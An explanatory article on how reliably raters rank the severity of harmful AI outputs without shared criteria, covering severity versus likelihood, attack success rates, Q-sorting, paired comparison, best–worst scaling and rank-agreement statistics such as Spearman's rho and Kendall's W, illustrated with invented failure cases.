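# How reliably raters rank the severity of AI output harms without shared criteria

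## Severity, ranking and shared criteria

Severity ranking orders harmful events from least to most serious. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems apply it to failure cases, which are recorded instances of a system behaving harmfully or wrongly. Many failure cases come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful or unwanted behaviour. People, or language models used in their place, then judge how severe each case is. Shared criteria are written rules, worked examples or group discussion that give all the judges the same basis for deciding what makes one case more severe than another. Without shared criteria, judges use their own standards, and their rankings agree only in part.

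Two raters who both think carefully can still rank the same outputs differently. In an invented example, a shop's chatbot calls a customer an ethnic slur, a health assistant tells a parent to give a feverish child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller, and a general-purpose assistant prints a named woman's home address. A nurse might rank the dose as most severe because it could kill the child, then the address, and the slur last because it injures nobody physically. A caseworker at a women's shelter might rank the address first because she has seen violent men trace their former partners. She might put the slur second because it has done its damage by the time the customer reads it, and the dose last because most parents would check the packet.

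*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) describes several of the choices that such rankings depend on. A slur is an instance harm, the paper's term for harm that a single output does by itself. Outputs also differ in whom they harm. The customer and the parent read the text that endangers them or their family, whereas the woman at the address may never have used the system. The judgement also depends on context, since wording that is acceptable in a news summary may be out of place in a customer-service chat.

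The three harms also leave different kinds of evidence. Medicine already has a scale for harm from the dose. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave clinicians the World Health Organization's five classes of patient harm, which run from none to death. Those classes are of little use for rating harm from a disclosed address. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, privacy harm may be a loss of control over one's life or the fear of future misuse, and it need not leave a visible trace.

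In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to AI systems. Raters gave higher ratings to requests involving direct dangers, such as self-harm or harm to children, than to those involving psychological or social harm. Raters who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings overall, but the effect was small. Raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for the content of the requests.

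Evaluators still rank harms because a development team can repair only so many faults before a release, and a test report has to list some failures before others. Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" approach for regulators in the same position, who assess severity, set a threshold, and estimate probability only for the systems above it. Ranking also needs no common unit. Money is a suitable measure of damage to property but not of damage to free expression or democracy. Courts do sometimes set a sum for harms other than property damage, and an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred, but no standard scale of awards covers a slur, an overdose and a disclosed address. Gasiola and colleagues argue that evaluators can still compare such harms by degree.

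### Severity, likelihood and attack success

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and risk combines severity with likelihood. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk this way, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes an almost identical definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a parent document of many product-safety standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) keeps severity and likelihood in separate columns for each hazard.

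The simplest way to combine them is expected risk, which Gasiola and colleagues write as the sum, over all possible harmful events, of each event's probability times its severity:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Suppose the slur has a severity of 10 and occurs in one conversation in 100, while the overdose has a severity of 1,000 and occurs in one conversation in 100,000. The expected risk per conversation is 0.1 for the slur and 0.01 for the overdose, so the slur ranks first by risk even though the overdose is more severe. The probability also depends on whether raters consider a single conversation or many. An overdose is unlikely in any one conversation, but about ten would be expected in a million.

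In practice, people find it hard to separate severity from likelihood. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages, rating the severity of potential harm and its likelihood on separate scales. The scores correlated at 0.914, close to the maximum of 1. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were working from an overall impression of risk. The correlation could also partly reflect the responses themselves, if the most harmful advice is also the advice people are most likely to follow. Still, an evaluator who is given only the word "severity" may well take likelihood into account, as the caseworker did when she trusted parents to check the packet.

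Red-team studies more often classify each output as safe or unsafe and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judged successful. The slur, the overdose and the address would each count as one success. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) instead graded the actions of AI agents on seven levels, according to whether an action was reversible, reached another party or expanded the agent's privileges. With one defence, the attack success rate was zero, but information still leaked to another party.

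A yes-or-no verdict also depends on the evaluator's threshold, so two people who rank outputs in the same order of severity can disagree about which are unsafe. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models and obtained success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. Using a single judge's scores on a five-point scale, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as success and 1.3% when only the top score did. Some evaluators in effect checked whether the model had complied with the request, and others checked whether the text could do harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition.

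Severity is also separate from how easily testers obtained an output, which bears on the likelihood of harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates the probability of success for a particular set of attack goals, resources and conditions. If a model reveals a woman's home address, she is equally exposed whether it took one polite request or 500 disguised attempts.

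### Rating and ranking

A rating gives each case a value on a scale, independently of the other cases, while a ranking puts the cases in order. If the nurse scores the slur, the address and the overdose 3, 4 and 5 for severity, and a colleague scores them 1, 2 and 4, they disagree on every rating but rank the cases in the same order.

In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms in language models, four annotators rated how harmful a set of prompts was. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99 between rankings. However, these rankings were of whole categories, and averaging over many prompts can hide disagreements about individual ones.

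*The Measurement of Values for Children*, an analysis of an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults, describes the drawbacks of rating and ranking. People who rate desirable qualities one at a time tend to call nearly all of them desirable, and evaluators who see only serious failures could easily bunch their ratings in a similar way. Ranking forces a choice, but by one estimate it takes three times as long. A forced-distribution sort, in which each column must hold a fixed number of cases, is a ranking that permits ties only in planned numbers. Earlier studies reviewed in the analysis found that the two methods gave similar average orders for a group, but that one person's ratings and rankings matched much less well. Alwin and Krosnick also report similar group orders from the 1980 survey in *The measurement of values in surveys*.

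Raters may also agree more when they rank items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each of three genres, judge 150 Chinese paintings twice, once by scoring them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It was 0.795 for rankings built from the pairs and 0.697 for rankings built from the scores, and the gap remained when they equalised the number of judgements. This is at best a hint about severity, because judging paintings differs from judging harms and experts in Chinese painting work within a tradition that has explicit criteria.

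A ranking doesn't show how much worse one output is than another. The order "overdose, address, slur" is the same whether the overdose is slightly worse than the address or vastly worse. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) illustrates this with people's judgements of language-model responses. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), comparisons can also magnify trivial differences in tone, and they can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

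### Agreement and validity

Agreement is how closely different raters' judgements of the same cases match. Validity is whether a ranking reflects the harm it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately absurd definition, under which an output is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two people could apply that definition identically, but it has nothing to do with safety.

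Less obvious rules fail in the same way. Evaluators who ordered outputs by the number of offensive words would agree almost perfectly, but they would rank the slur above the overdose every time. Shared ignorance can also produce agreement. Wan and colleagues noticed during their own labelling that an annotator who can program can check whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Three evaluators with no medical knowledge could agree completely because they all missed the tenfold dose.

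Low agreement is harder to interpret. If two people rank outputs in opposite orders, they may each be consistently measuring something different, though they can't both be right if they are measuring the same thing. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists in their study, one said the first question was always whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about cultural context.

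### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Whether such differences are a problem depends on what the organisers wanted from the exercise. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. In descriptive annotation, organisers invite raters to apply their own beliefs, much as in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they ask raters to apply one belief set out in guidelines.

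The same disagreement means different things under each. Suppose the nurse and the caseworker disagree about the leaked address. In a descriptive exercise, their disagreement is a finding, because it shows that people with different experience weigh exposure differently. Averaging their answers would conceal this. If the organisers had told both to rank by the worst physical injury that could follow, the disagreement would be an error to trace. Either one of them misapplied the rule, or the rule didn't make clear whether an attack by a stalker counts.

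Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive annotation makes it hard to tell a rater's sincere belief from a lapse of attention, because there is no correct answer to check against. They are more critical of organisers who don't choose between surveying opinion and applying one standard, because the resulting data serve neither purpose well.

Instructions can greatly affect how much raters agree. One experiment randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the group that gave personal opinions scored 0.20, the group with only a short definition of hate speech scored 0.15, and the group with detailed guidelines scored 0.78. These were yes-or-no labels, so the experiment cannot show whether guidelines would improve agreement as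 much when raters rank severity.

Organisers can fix some criteria and leave others to the raters. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) break the definition of hate speech into five parts, including the target group and the potential consequences, and suggest deciding for each part whether to fix it or leave it open. Organisers of a severity ranking could likewise tell raters to ignore likelihood but let them decide how to weigh privacy against bodily injury. Some disagreement would remain under any wording, since experts differ over borderline cases even in criminal law, as Khurana and colleagues note.

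### Four degrees of guidance

Studies of harm judgements differ widely in how much they tell their raters. Four degrees cover most of the range.

| Guidance | What raters receive | What raters decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | The cases and a question | What counts as harm, and what makes it severe |
| Definition only | A statement of what counts as harm | How to order the harms that fit it |
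| End-point examples | A sample case for each end of the scale | Where everything in between belongs |
| Full rubric with training | A description of each level of severity, with practice or discussion | Cases that the descriptions do not settle |

Röttger and colleagues gave their opinion group no guidance and their short-definition group only a definition. Agreement was nearly identical in the two groups, which suggests that a definition alone may change little. Li and colleagues gave raters an example for each end of their scale, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help in trafficking children at 100, and told them to fill in the rest from their own values.

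Jafari and colleagues gave raters a full rubric, with a written description of every point on each scale, and a 90-minute session of discussion and practice. Raters still agreed poorly on severity. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the responses, was 0.186 for a single rater, far below the conventional minimum of 0.40. A place on the list is therefore based on what raters received and does not predict how well they will agree.

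Even a long rubric can leave out some harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defined five levels of severity across ten areas of harm, none of which covered harm to AI systems themselves. The survey included questions about the risk to AI welfare, but the paper's main chart omits that risk.

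## How severity rankings are collected

Organisers can get a severity ranking from a rater in five ways. The rater can rank all the cases in a single list, sort them into columns of fixed size, repeatedly choose the worse of two cases, choose the most and least severe of four, or score each case on a scale. The workload varies greatly by method, as these counts for one rater show.

| Procedure | One judgement | 16 cases | 200 cases |
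|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Giving a case its place in the list | 16 | 200 |
| Forced-distribution sort | Putting a case in a column | 16 | 200 |
| Paired comparison | Choosing the worse of two cases | 120 | 19,900 |
| Best–worst scaling | Choosing the most and least severe of four | 24 to 32 | 300 to 400 |
| Scale rating | Scoring one case | 16 | 200 |

Some procedures take more effort than the counts indicate. To place the last case in a list of 200, a rater has to compare it with at least some of the other 199, but to score it, the rater may only need to read it and choose a number.

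### Full ranking

In a full ranking, the rater sees every case at once, as cards on a table or a list on a screen, and arranges them from most to least severe. This produces a strict order, so ranking 16 cases also shows which case the rater considers more severe in each of the 120 possible pairs.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) presents a measure of how unevenly AI harms fall on different groups of people. Its only severity input is a ranking of the groups from least to most severely affected, so giving the general public a severity of 9 instead of 10 doesn't change the result. Since people could reasonably rank the groups differently, the paper also tests the measure with alternative rankings.

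Long lists are the main difficulty. A rater can usually pick out the worst and the mildest of 16 cases, but the choice between eighth and ninth place may be a guess, and the finished list doesn't show which placements were guesses. Raters also can't record a tie when they think two cases are equally severe.

The layout of the cases can also influence how raters rank them. Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century pioneer of experimental psychology, noticed that people shown a set of objects all at once tended to prefer those in the middle, whatever they were. According to *Comments on Professor Howard's Quest-Sort* (Brown, 1995), Fechner introduced paired comparison to avoid this effect. His subjects were judging what they liked, not what was harmful, but shuffling the cases for each rater is an easy precaution.

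### Forced-distribution sorting

A forced-distribution sort requires fewer fine distinctions than a full ranking. It comes from Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935 to study personal points of view, and researchers who use that method call it a Q-sort. Typically, each participant sorts a set of statements from "most disagree" to "most agree", and the researcher then compares the participants' whole sorts.

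In *A Primer on Q Methodology*, Brown (1993) stresses that there is no right or wrong way to do a Q-sort, because sorters are expressing their own views. The method therefore suits organisers who want to learn how people rank harms without shared criteria. Brown also argues that validity matters less, because there is no outside standard for a person's own perspective. This is only partly true of severity rankings, because a rater can be wrong about whether an overdose would kill a child.

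There appears to be no published study in which people sorted AI outputs by severity into a forced distribution. The following example, with 16 failure cases, is invented.

The organisers first choose the cases. Q researchers aim for a small set that represents a larger collection, and Brown describes crossing two sets of categories in a grid and taking equal numbers from each cell. Here the organisers could cross the person harmed (the user or someone else) with the kind of harm (physical or other) and take four cases from each of the four cells. Raters place each case relative to the others, so the choice of cases affects the ranking. A leaked address would probably rank near the top among 15 rude replies but near the middle among 15 dangerous medical errors.

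They then print each case on a card and give one instruction, such as "sort these from least to most severe". The rater reads all 16 cards before placing any of them, makes three rough piles (more severe, less severe and the rest), and spreads the piles over seven columns:

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

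The rater can move cards until the arrangement seems right. Cases in the same column count as equal, so the finished sort ranks one case above the other in 106 of the 120 pairs and leaves 14 tied. Brown recommends interviewing the rater afterwards, starting with the cards at the two ends. If raters were given no criteria, the interview may be the organisers' only evidence of the standards the raters used.

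Cards are impractical for raters who work remotely. Howard (1995), in *Quest-Sort*, tried having participants score all the items on paper instead. In a sample of 31 students, the results were reasonably similar to those from cards, and the paper version took about a third less time. Brown was unimpressed by the time saved, arguing that getting to know someone's point of view takes time.

### Comparing two sorts

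Every completed sort contains the same 16 scores. They average 0, and their squares sum to 40:

(1 × 9) + (2 × 4) + (3 × 1) + (4 × 0) + (3 × 1) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 9) = 40

Let x and y be two raters' scores for the same case, and d the difference between them. Because both sorts have an average of 0 and squares that sum to 40, the correlation between them is Σxy/40. The squared differences sum to 40 + 40 − 2Σxy, and substituting gives

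r = 1 − Σd²/80

If two raters sort the cases identically, r = 1. If one rater then swaps the case in the +3 column with a case from the +2 column, each case moves by one column, so Σd² is 2 and r is 0.975. If the rater instead swaps the most and least severe cases, each moves by six columns, so Σd² is 72 and r drops to 0.10, even though the two raters still agree exactly on the other 14 cases.

The nurse and the caseworker from the earlier example would fall in between. Suppose the nurse gives the overdose +3, the address +2 and the slur −1, while the caseworker gives the overdose −1, the address +3 and the slur +2. If they place the remaining 13 cases identically, the differences are 4, 1 and 3, Σd² is 26, and r is 0.675.

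Brown's rule of thumb is that a correlation is larger than chance would produce if it is at least 2 to 2.5 times 1/√N, where N is the number of items. For 16 cases, the threshold is 0.50 to 0.63. The correlation between the two raters who disagreed only about the extreme cases would fall far below it, as would the correlation between two raters who disagreed about nearly everything. To tell these pairs apart, organisers need to look at the cards as well as the coefficient.

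### What a fixed distribution removes and what it destroys

On an ordinary scale, one rater may call nearly everything serious while another reserves the top scores for deaths. A fixed distribution removes this difference in leniency, since every rater's scores have the same average and spread. It also prevents raters from crowding cases together, such as by putting 12 of the 16 in the top two columns.

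Forced sorting also removes other rating habits. Brown describes older research in which people who rated items on a nine-point scale favoured evenly spaced values, such as 2, 4, 6 and 8, so their answers reflected the scale as well as the items. According to Brown, Stephenson adopted forced sorting to overcome such habits.

The drawback of a sort is that it records only relative severity. A set of 16 clumsy phrasings and a set of 16 fatal medical errors would each produce one case at +3 and one at −3. A score of 0 means the middle of the set, not harmless. A rater who considers all 16 cases mild cannot record that opinion, and anyone who later sees only the columns could mistake the +3 case for a grave one.

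Ties can also be lost, because a rater who finds two cases equally bad and worse than all the others must still put one in the +3 column and the other in the +2 column. The four cases in the middle column count as tied even if the rater could easily have ranked them.

Organisers can keep some of the lost information by recording the three rough piles before the rater spreads them out. Brown notes that sorters come close to judging each item on its own at this stage. If the piles are labelled "serious", "minor" and "unsure", organisers can see that one rater put two cases in the serious pile and another put 14 there, even if their final columns match.

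### Finding groups with different standards

A forced sort is particularly useful for finding out whether raters disagree at random or fall into groups. Suppose a nurse, a pharmacist, a caseworker and a privacy lawyer each sort the 16 cases. The nurse's and pharmacist's sorts correlate at 0.80, as do the caseworker's and lawyer's, but every correlation between the two pairs is only 0.10. Each pair agrees closely, but the average of the six correlations is 0.33, which could be mistaken for weak agreement among all four raters. Averaging the four sorts would also hide the difference between the two pairs' rankings.

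Factor analysis is a way to find such groups in the table of correlations. It describes each sort as a mixture of a few underlying orders, called factors. A rater's loading on a factor is the correlation between that rater's sort and the factor. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation between cases the factor accounts for, in units where each rater's sort contributes 1.

In this example the eigenvalues are 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so two factors account for 3.6 of the 4 units, or 90%. All four people load at 0.71 on one factor. The nurse and the pharmacist load at 0.63 on the other, and the caseworker and the lawyer load at −0.63. These loadings make the groups hard to see, so analysts rotate the factors, describing the same data along different axes. After a 45-degree rotation, the nurse and the pharmacist load at 0.95 on one factor and 0.05 on the other, and the caseworker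 and the lawyer show the reverse pattern.

The analysts can then build a composite sort for each factor, a hypothetical sort that best represents the order its members share. Comparing the two composites would show which cases the groups rank differently.

Brown demonstrates the method with ten sorts of 20 statements about Q methodology itself. One sort was his own, and he composed the other nine to represent other points of view. Two main factors emerged. Eight sorts belonged to one factor, five with positive loadings and three, including Brown's, with negative loadings, so these two groups held roughly opposite views. In a severity exercise, a strong negative loading would mean that a rater ranked harms near the bottom that others ranked near the top.

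Deciding how many factors to keep takes some judgement. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024), a Q-sort study of professionals who design software for its users, gives two common rules: a factor should have an eigenvalue above 1, and at least two people's sorts should load more strongly on it than on any other factor. Five factors in that study met the eigenvalue rule, but one of them had only one person's sort loading most strongly on it. When there are few raters, a factor that seems to represent a group may reflect one person's unusual views.

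The analyst's expectations can also influence the rotation. Brown rotated his factors to bring together two scholars whose views he suspected were related, and he defends following such hunches as a way of exploring the data. A standard automatic rotation would have given much the same result in his example, but he says the two approaches often differ. An evaluator who expected to find a medical camp and a privacy camp could rotate towards them in the same way, so evaluators should report how they chose the rotation.

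The groups also don't show how common each standard is. According to Brown, Q studies rarely include more than 50 people because their purpose is to discover which points of view exist. If two of four raters share the nurse's order, that doesn't mean half of all evaluators would.

### The dispute over forced and free sorting

Q researchers have long disagreed about whether sorters should have to fill columns of fixed size, and Brown lists several critics of the usual practice. Bolland (1985) proposed letting people use the columns as they liked. Livson and Nichols (1956) wanted to keep fixed columns but make them equal in size, so that sorters would make as many distinctions as possible. In the 16-case example, spreading the cases as evenly as possible over seven columns would distinguish only 109 pairs instead of 106.

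Brown calls the dispute a "non-issue", and simulations give him some support. Cottle and McKeown (1980), in *The Forced-Free Distinction in Q Technique*, extended an earlier simulation of his. They constructed 16 sorts of 45 statements, keeping the order the same as far as possible but greatly varying the number of statements in each column. One sort had nearly equal numbers in the two end columns and none in between. A seventeenth sort was in random order. The first 16 all loaded above 0.90 on a single factor, and the random sort loaded on another. Column sizes therefore had little effect on which sorts the analysis grouped together.

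However, Cottle and McKeown acknowledge that column sizes do change the correlations between individual sorts. They leave this problem aside, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reports those correlations as a measure of agreement. Suppose two raters would put the 16 cases in the same order, but one completes the seven-column sort and the other only separates the eight more severe cases from the eight less severe. Their sorts correlate at only 0.79. A reader would take the gap between 0.79 and 1 for disagreement about severity, when the raters differ only in how finely they divided the cases.

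The simulations also fixed the order of the statements in advance, so they can't show whether real people order cases differently when they have to fill columns of a set size.

Supporters of free sorting can argue that how people use the columns may be informative. Cottle and McKeown cite Sherif and Sherif (1967), who found that people with a strong personal stake in an issue used fewer categories to judge it. A caseworker who has seen what stalkers do might make only two piles, intolerable and trivial. A forced sort would hide that pattern, and Cottle and McKeown suggest that people with unusual distributions may be among the most interesting to study.

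Stephenson would reply that two piles may reflect only a habit of using scales that way. Brown, who studied under Stephenson, accepts that reasoning, but when he sorted opinions about Q methodology himself, he placed the claim that column sizes must follow a bell curve among the statements he disagreed with most. He considers the choice of shape arbitrary but thinks sorters should keep to whatever shape the study has adopted.

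Which kind of sort suits severity rankings depends on what the organisers intend to report. Either kind will probably do if they only want to find groups of like-minded raters. If they want to report correlations as agreement, all raters should fill the same columns, and the organisers should ask them separately how severe the cases are in absolute terms.

### Paired comparison

In paired comparison, the rater sees two cases and says which is worse. Comparing every pair among N cases takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Education researchers use the same procedure, called comparative judgement, to mark pupils' work.

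The simplest way to build a ranking is to count how often raters judge each case to be the worse of a pair. With many raters, the size of the majority also helps indicate how far apart two cases are. If 95 of 100 raters call the overdose worse than the slur, but only 55 call it worse than the leaked address, the overdose is probably closer in severity to the leaked address than to the slur. In 1927, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published a method for converting such majorities into distances on a scale. The method relies on disagreement among raters, because a unanimous result doesn't show how large the gap is.

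Each comparison can be quick. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) recruited 130 people online to judge how human-like an animated figure's gestures were, by comparing pairs of videos and by rating videos from 1 to 5. The two methods produced similar orders, but comparisons were slightly faster and had higher agreement between raters. The paper also cites a study in which people judged men's physical strength from photographs of their bodies and completed the comparisons 67% faster than the ratings.

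Not all the evidence favours paired comparison. Brown reports that a 1932 review of research on pleasantness judged it the least effective of three methods, followed by ranking, with judging items one at a time the best. None of this research concerned harm, and glancing at two photographs takes far less effort than reading two long chatbot conversations. In a complete set of 120 pairs, each of the 16 cases appears 15 times, so a rater would have to reread each case or rely on memory.

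Organisers can reduce the number of comparisons each rater makes by dividing the pairs among raters or using only a sample. The ranking then describes the group, and each rater may give too few answers for organisers to reconstruct that rater's own ranking. This is a serious drawback if they want to know whether raters have different standards.

Without shared criteria, the standard a rater applies may also depend on the pair being compared. A rater might compare the overdose with the address by physical danger, then compare the address with the slur by how personal the attack is. Switching standards between pairs is one way circular rankings can arise.

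### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling reduces the number of questions by showing several cases at once, usually four. The rater picks the most and least severe. With four cases, those two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, explain that the method needs about 1.5 to 2 sets for each item, with each item appearing alongside different companions. For 16 failure cases and 32 sets, each case appears eight times. Its score is then

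Score = share of appearances as most severe − share of appearances as least severe

If a rater picks the overdose as most severe in six of its eight appearances and never as least severe, its score is 0.75. An address leak that the rater picks twice as most severe and once as least severe scores 0.25 − 0.125, or 0.125. Scores run from −1 to 1, and organisers rank the cases by score.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Online workers used both methods to judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, giving the same total number of answers for each. To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split each method's answers into two halves, made a ranking from each half, and correlated the two rankings. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale.

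The difference in reliability was small with many answers, but best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many. It was also much more reliable on difficult items. For 83 positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", split-half reliability was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. The advantage might be larger for failure cases, which are more complicated than words, but a study of sentiment can't establish that.

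The comparison also counts one best–worst answer as equal to one rating, although the rater must consider four items and make two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the difference in mental effort, which may be slight for single words but is probably larger for long transcripts.

Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) later applied the method to a subject closer to harm in *Ruddit*, ranking 6,000 Reddit comments by offensiveness. They gave workers a broad description of offensive language, which included bullying, name-calling and hurtful sarcasm, and encouraged them to follow their instincts. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, so each comment received 48 judgements. The split-half reliability was 0.86.

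In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) also relied on workers' intuition. They gave workers brief instructions and a few examples instead of detailed rules, then asked them to judge which pairs of sentences were closest in meaning. Split-half reliability was 0.84 for 5,500 sentence pairs.

People can therefore produce stable group rankings from loose instructions. But neither Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study nor Ruddit is about AI harm, and offensiveness is a narrower quality than severity. Raters who compare two insults don't have to weigh a child's life against a woman's privacy. In addition, split-half reliability measures the consistency of many people's averaged answers, which can be stable even when individuals disagree a good deal.

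The workers in all three studies also had more in common than you would expect from the loose instructions. The researchers answered some of the questions in advance and excluded workers who matched fewer than about 70% of those answers. Abdalla and colleagues also showed workers the correct answer whenever they missed one. These checks catch careless workers, but they may also exclude sincere people with unusual standards or teach them the researchers' standard. A study of how people rank harms without shared criteria would do better to check attention with questions that don't depend on opinion.

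### Scale ratings turned into an order

Organisers can rank cases from scale ratings by averaging each case's ratings and sorting the averages. Scale rating is the only one of the five procedures that directly records absolute severity, so a rater who thinks all the cases are mild can give them all low scores.

*Farsight* (2024), which describes a tool to help developers anticipate the harms of AI applications, includes severity ratings. The cases described possible harms rather than recorded failures. Participants had either thought of the harms themselves or exported them from the tool and then curated them. Three raters per harm used a four-point scale to say how strongly they agreed that it would severely affect a particular group or person, and the researchers converted their answers to scores from 1 to 4. An average of three such scores can take only ten values, so any list of 16 cases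 would contain ties.

The Farsight researchers also divided the harms among the raters. This saves work, but a harm may then rank high just because it went to strict raters. Having every rater judge every harm avoids this problem but requires more judgements.

Individual raters are not very consistent either. Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed workers 180 of the words and phrases a second time, minutes to days later. Workers changed their score in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points on the nine-point scale. Changes were more common after longer intervals. If the scores of two failure cases differ by less than a point, their order could easily reverse if they were rated again the next day.

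Language models used as judges can also differ in how they use a scale. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses five models to score medical answers from 0 to 1. The paper profiles each model by how severely it scores, how finely it divides the scale and how much it influences the panel's median.

Organisers can correct for leniency afterwards by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores, provided everyone judged the same or comparable cases. They can still use the original scores to see how severe the cases seemed. No correction can restore distinctions a rater never made, so if someone gives 12 of the 16 cases the top score, the simplest remedy is to ask that person to rank those 12.

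## How agreement between rankings is measured

When several raters have ranked the same cases, a single number can express how closely their rankings match. Many statistics do this, and they can give very different values for the same rankings. In the following invented example, three raters rank six failure cases, A to F, with 1 as the most severe.

| Case | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Sum of ranks |
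|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

Rater 2 ranks the cases in the same order as rater 1, except for three swaps of neighbouring cases. Rater 3 agrees with rater 1 about the worst case but ranks E third instead of fifth and D last instead of fourth.

### Comparing two rankings

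Spearman's ρ (rho) is an ordinary correlation calculated from ranks. If n is the number of cases and d is the difference between the two raters' ranks for a case, then, provided there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 on average for random ones. Raters 1 and 2 differ by one place on each of the six cases, so the sum of the squared rank differences (Σd²) is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83.

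Kendall's τ (tau) is calculated from pairs of cases. A pair is concordant if both raters consider the same case more severe, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Six cases make 15 pairs. Raters 1 and 2 order 12 of the pairs the same way and three differently (A and B, C and D, E and F), so τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60.

| Raters | Σd² | ρ | Pairs in the same order | τ |
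|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 0.83 | 12 of 15 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 14 | 0.60 | 11 of 15 | 0.47 |
| 2 and 3 | 32 | 0.09 | 8 of 15 | 0.07 |

τ is easier to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order. For raters 2 and 3 that share is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin for each pair.

Like the correlation between two sorts, ρ gives extra weight to large disagreements. If a fourth rater copied rater 1's order but swapped A and F, ρ would be −0.43 and τ would be −0.20. AgreeStat's chapter *Measures of Association and Concordance* says that some researchers prefer τ for its statistical properties, but that these properties are unimportant for most practical work. Because τ is usually closer to 0 than ρ, readers need to know which one each study used before comparing results.

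### Comparing three or more rankings

With three raters, organisers can average the pairwise values. The mean ρ in the example is 0.50. They can also calculate Kendall's W, which measures how far apart the sums of ranks are. If the raters agreed perfectly, the sums would be 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. If they disagreed as much as possible, the sums would all be about equal. With m raters, and S as the sum of the squared differences between each case's rank sum and the average rank sum,

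W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

The average rank sum in the example is 10.5 and S is 105.5. Perfect agreement would give 157.5, so W is 105.5/157.5, or 0.67.

The same three rankings therefore give a mean ρ of 0.50 and a W of 0.67. To see why, let Q be the sum of one rater's squared deviations from the middle rank, which is (n³ − n)/12 for every rater, or 17.5 here. A rank sum's deviation is the total of the individual raters' deviations. Squaring that total and adding over all the cases gives m terms in which a rater is paired with himself or herself, each equal to Q, and m(m − 1) terms in which two different raters are paired, which average Q times the mean ρ. So

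S = Q(m + m(m − 1) × mean ρ)

Dividing by the largest possible S, which is m²Q, gives

W = (1 + (m − 1) × mean ρ) / m, or mean ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Kendall's W is higher than the average correlation between pairs of raters because it also counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. This raises W most when there are few raters.

| Raters | W when mean ρ is 0 | W when mean ρ is 0.50 |
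|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
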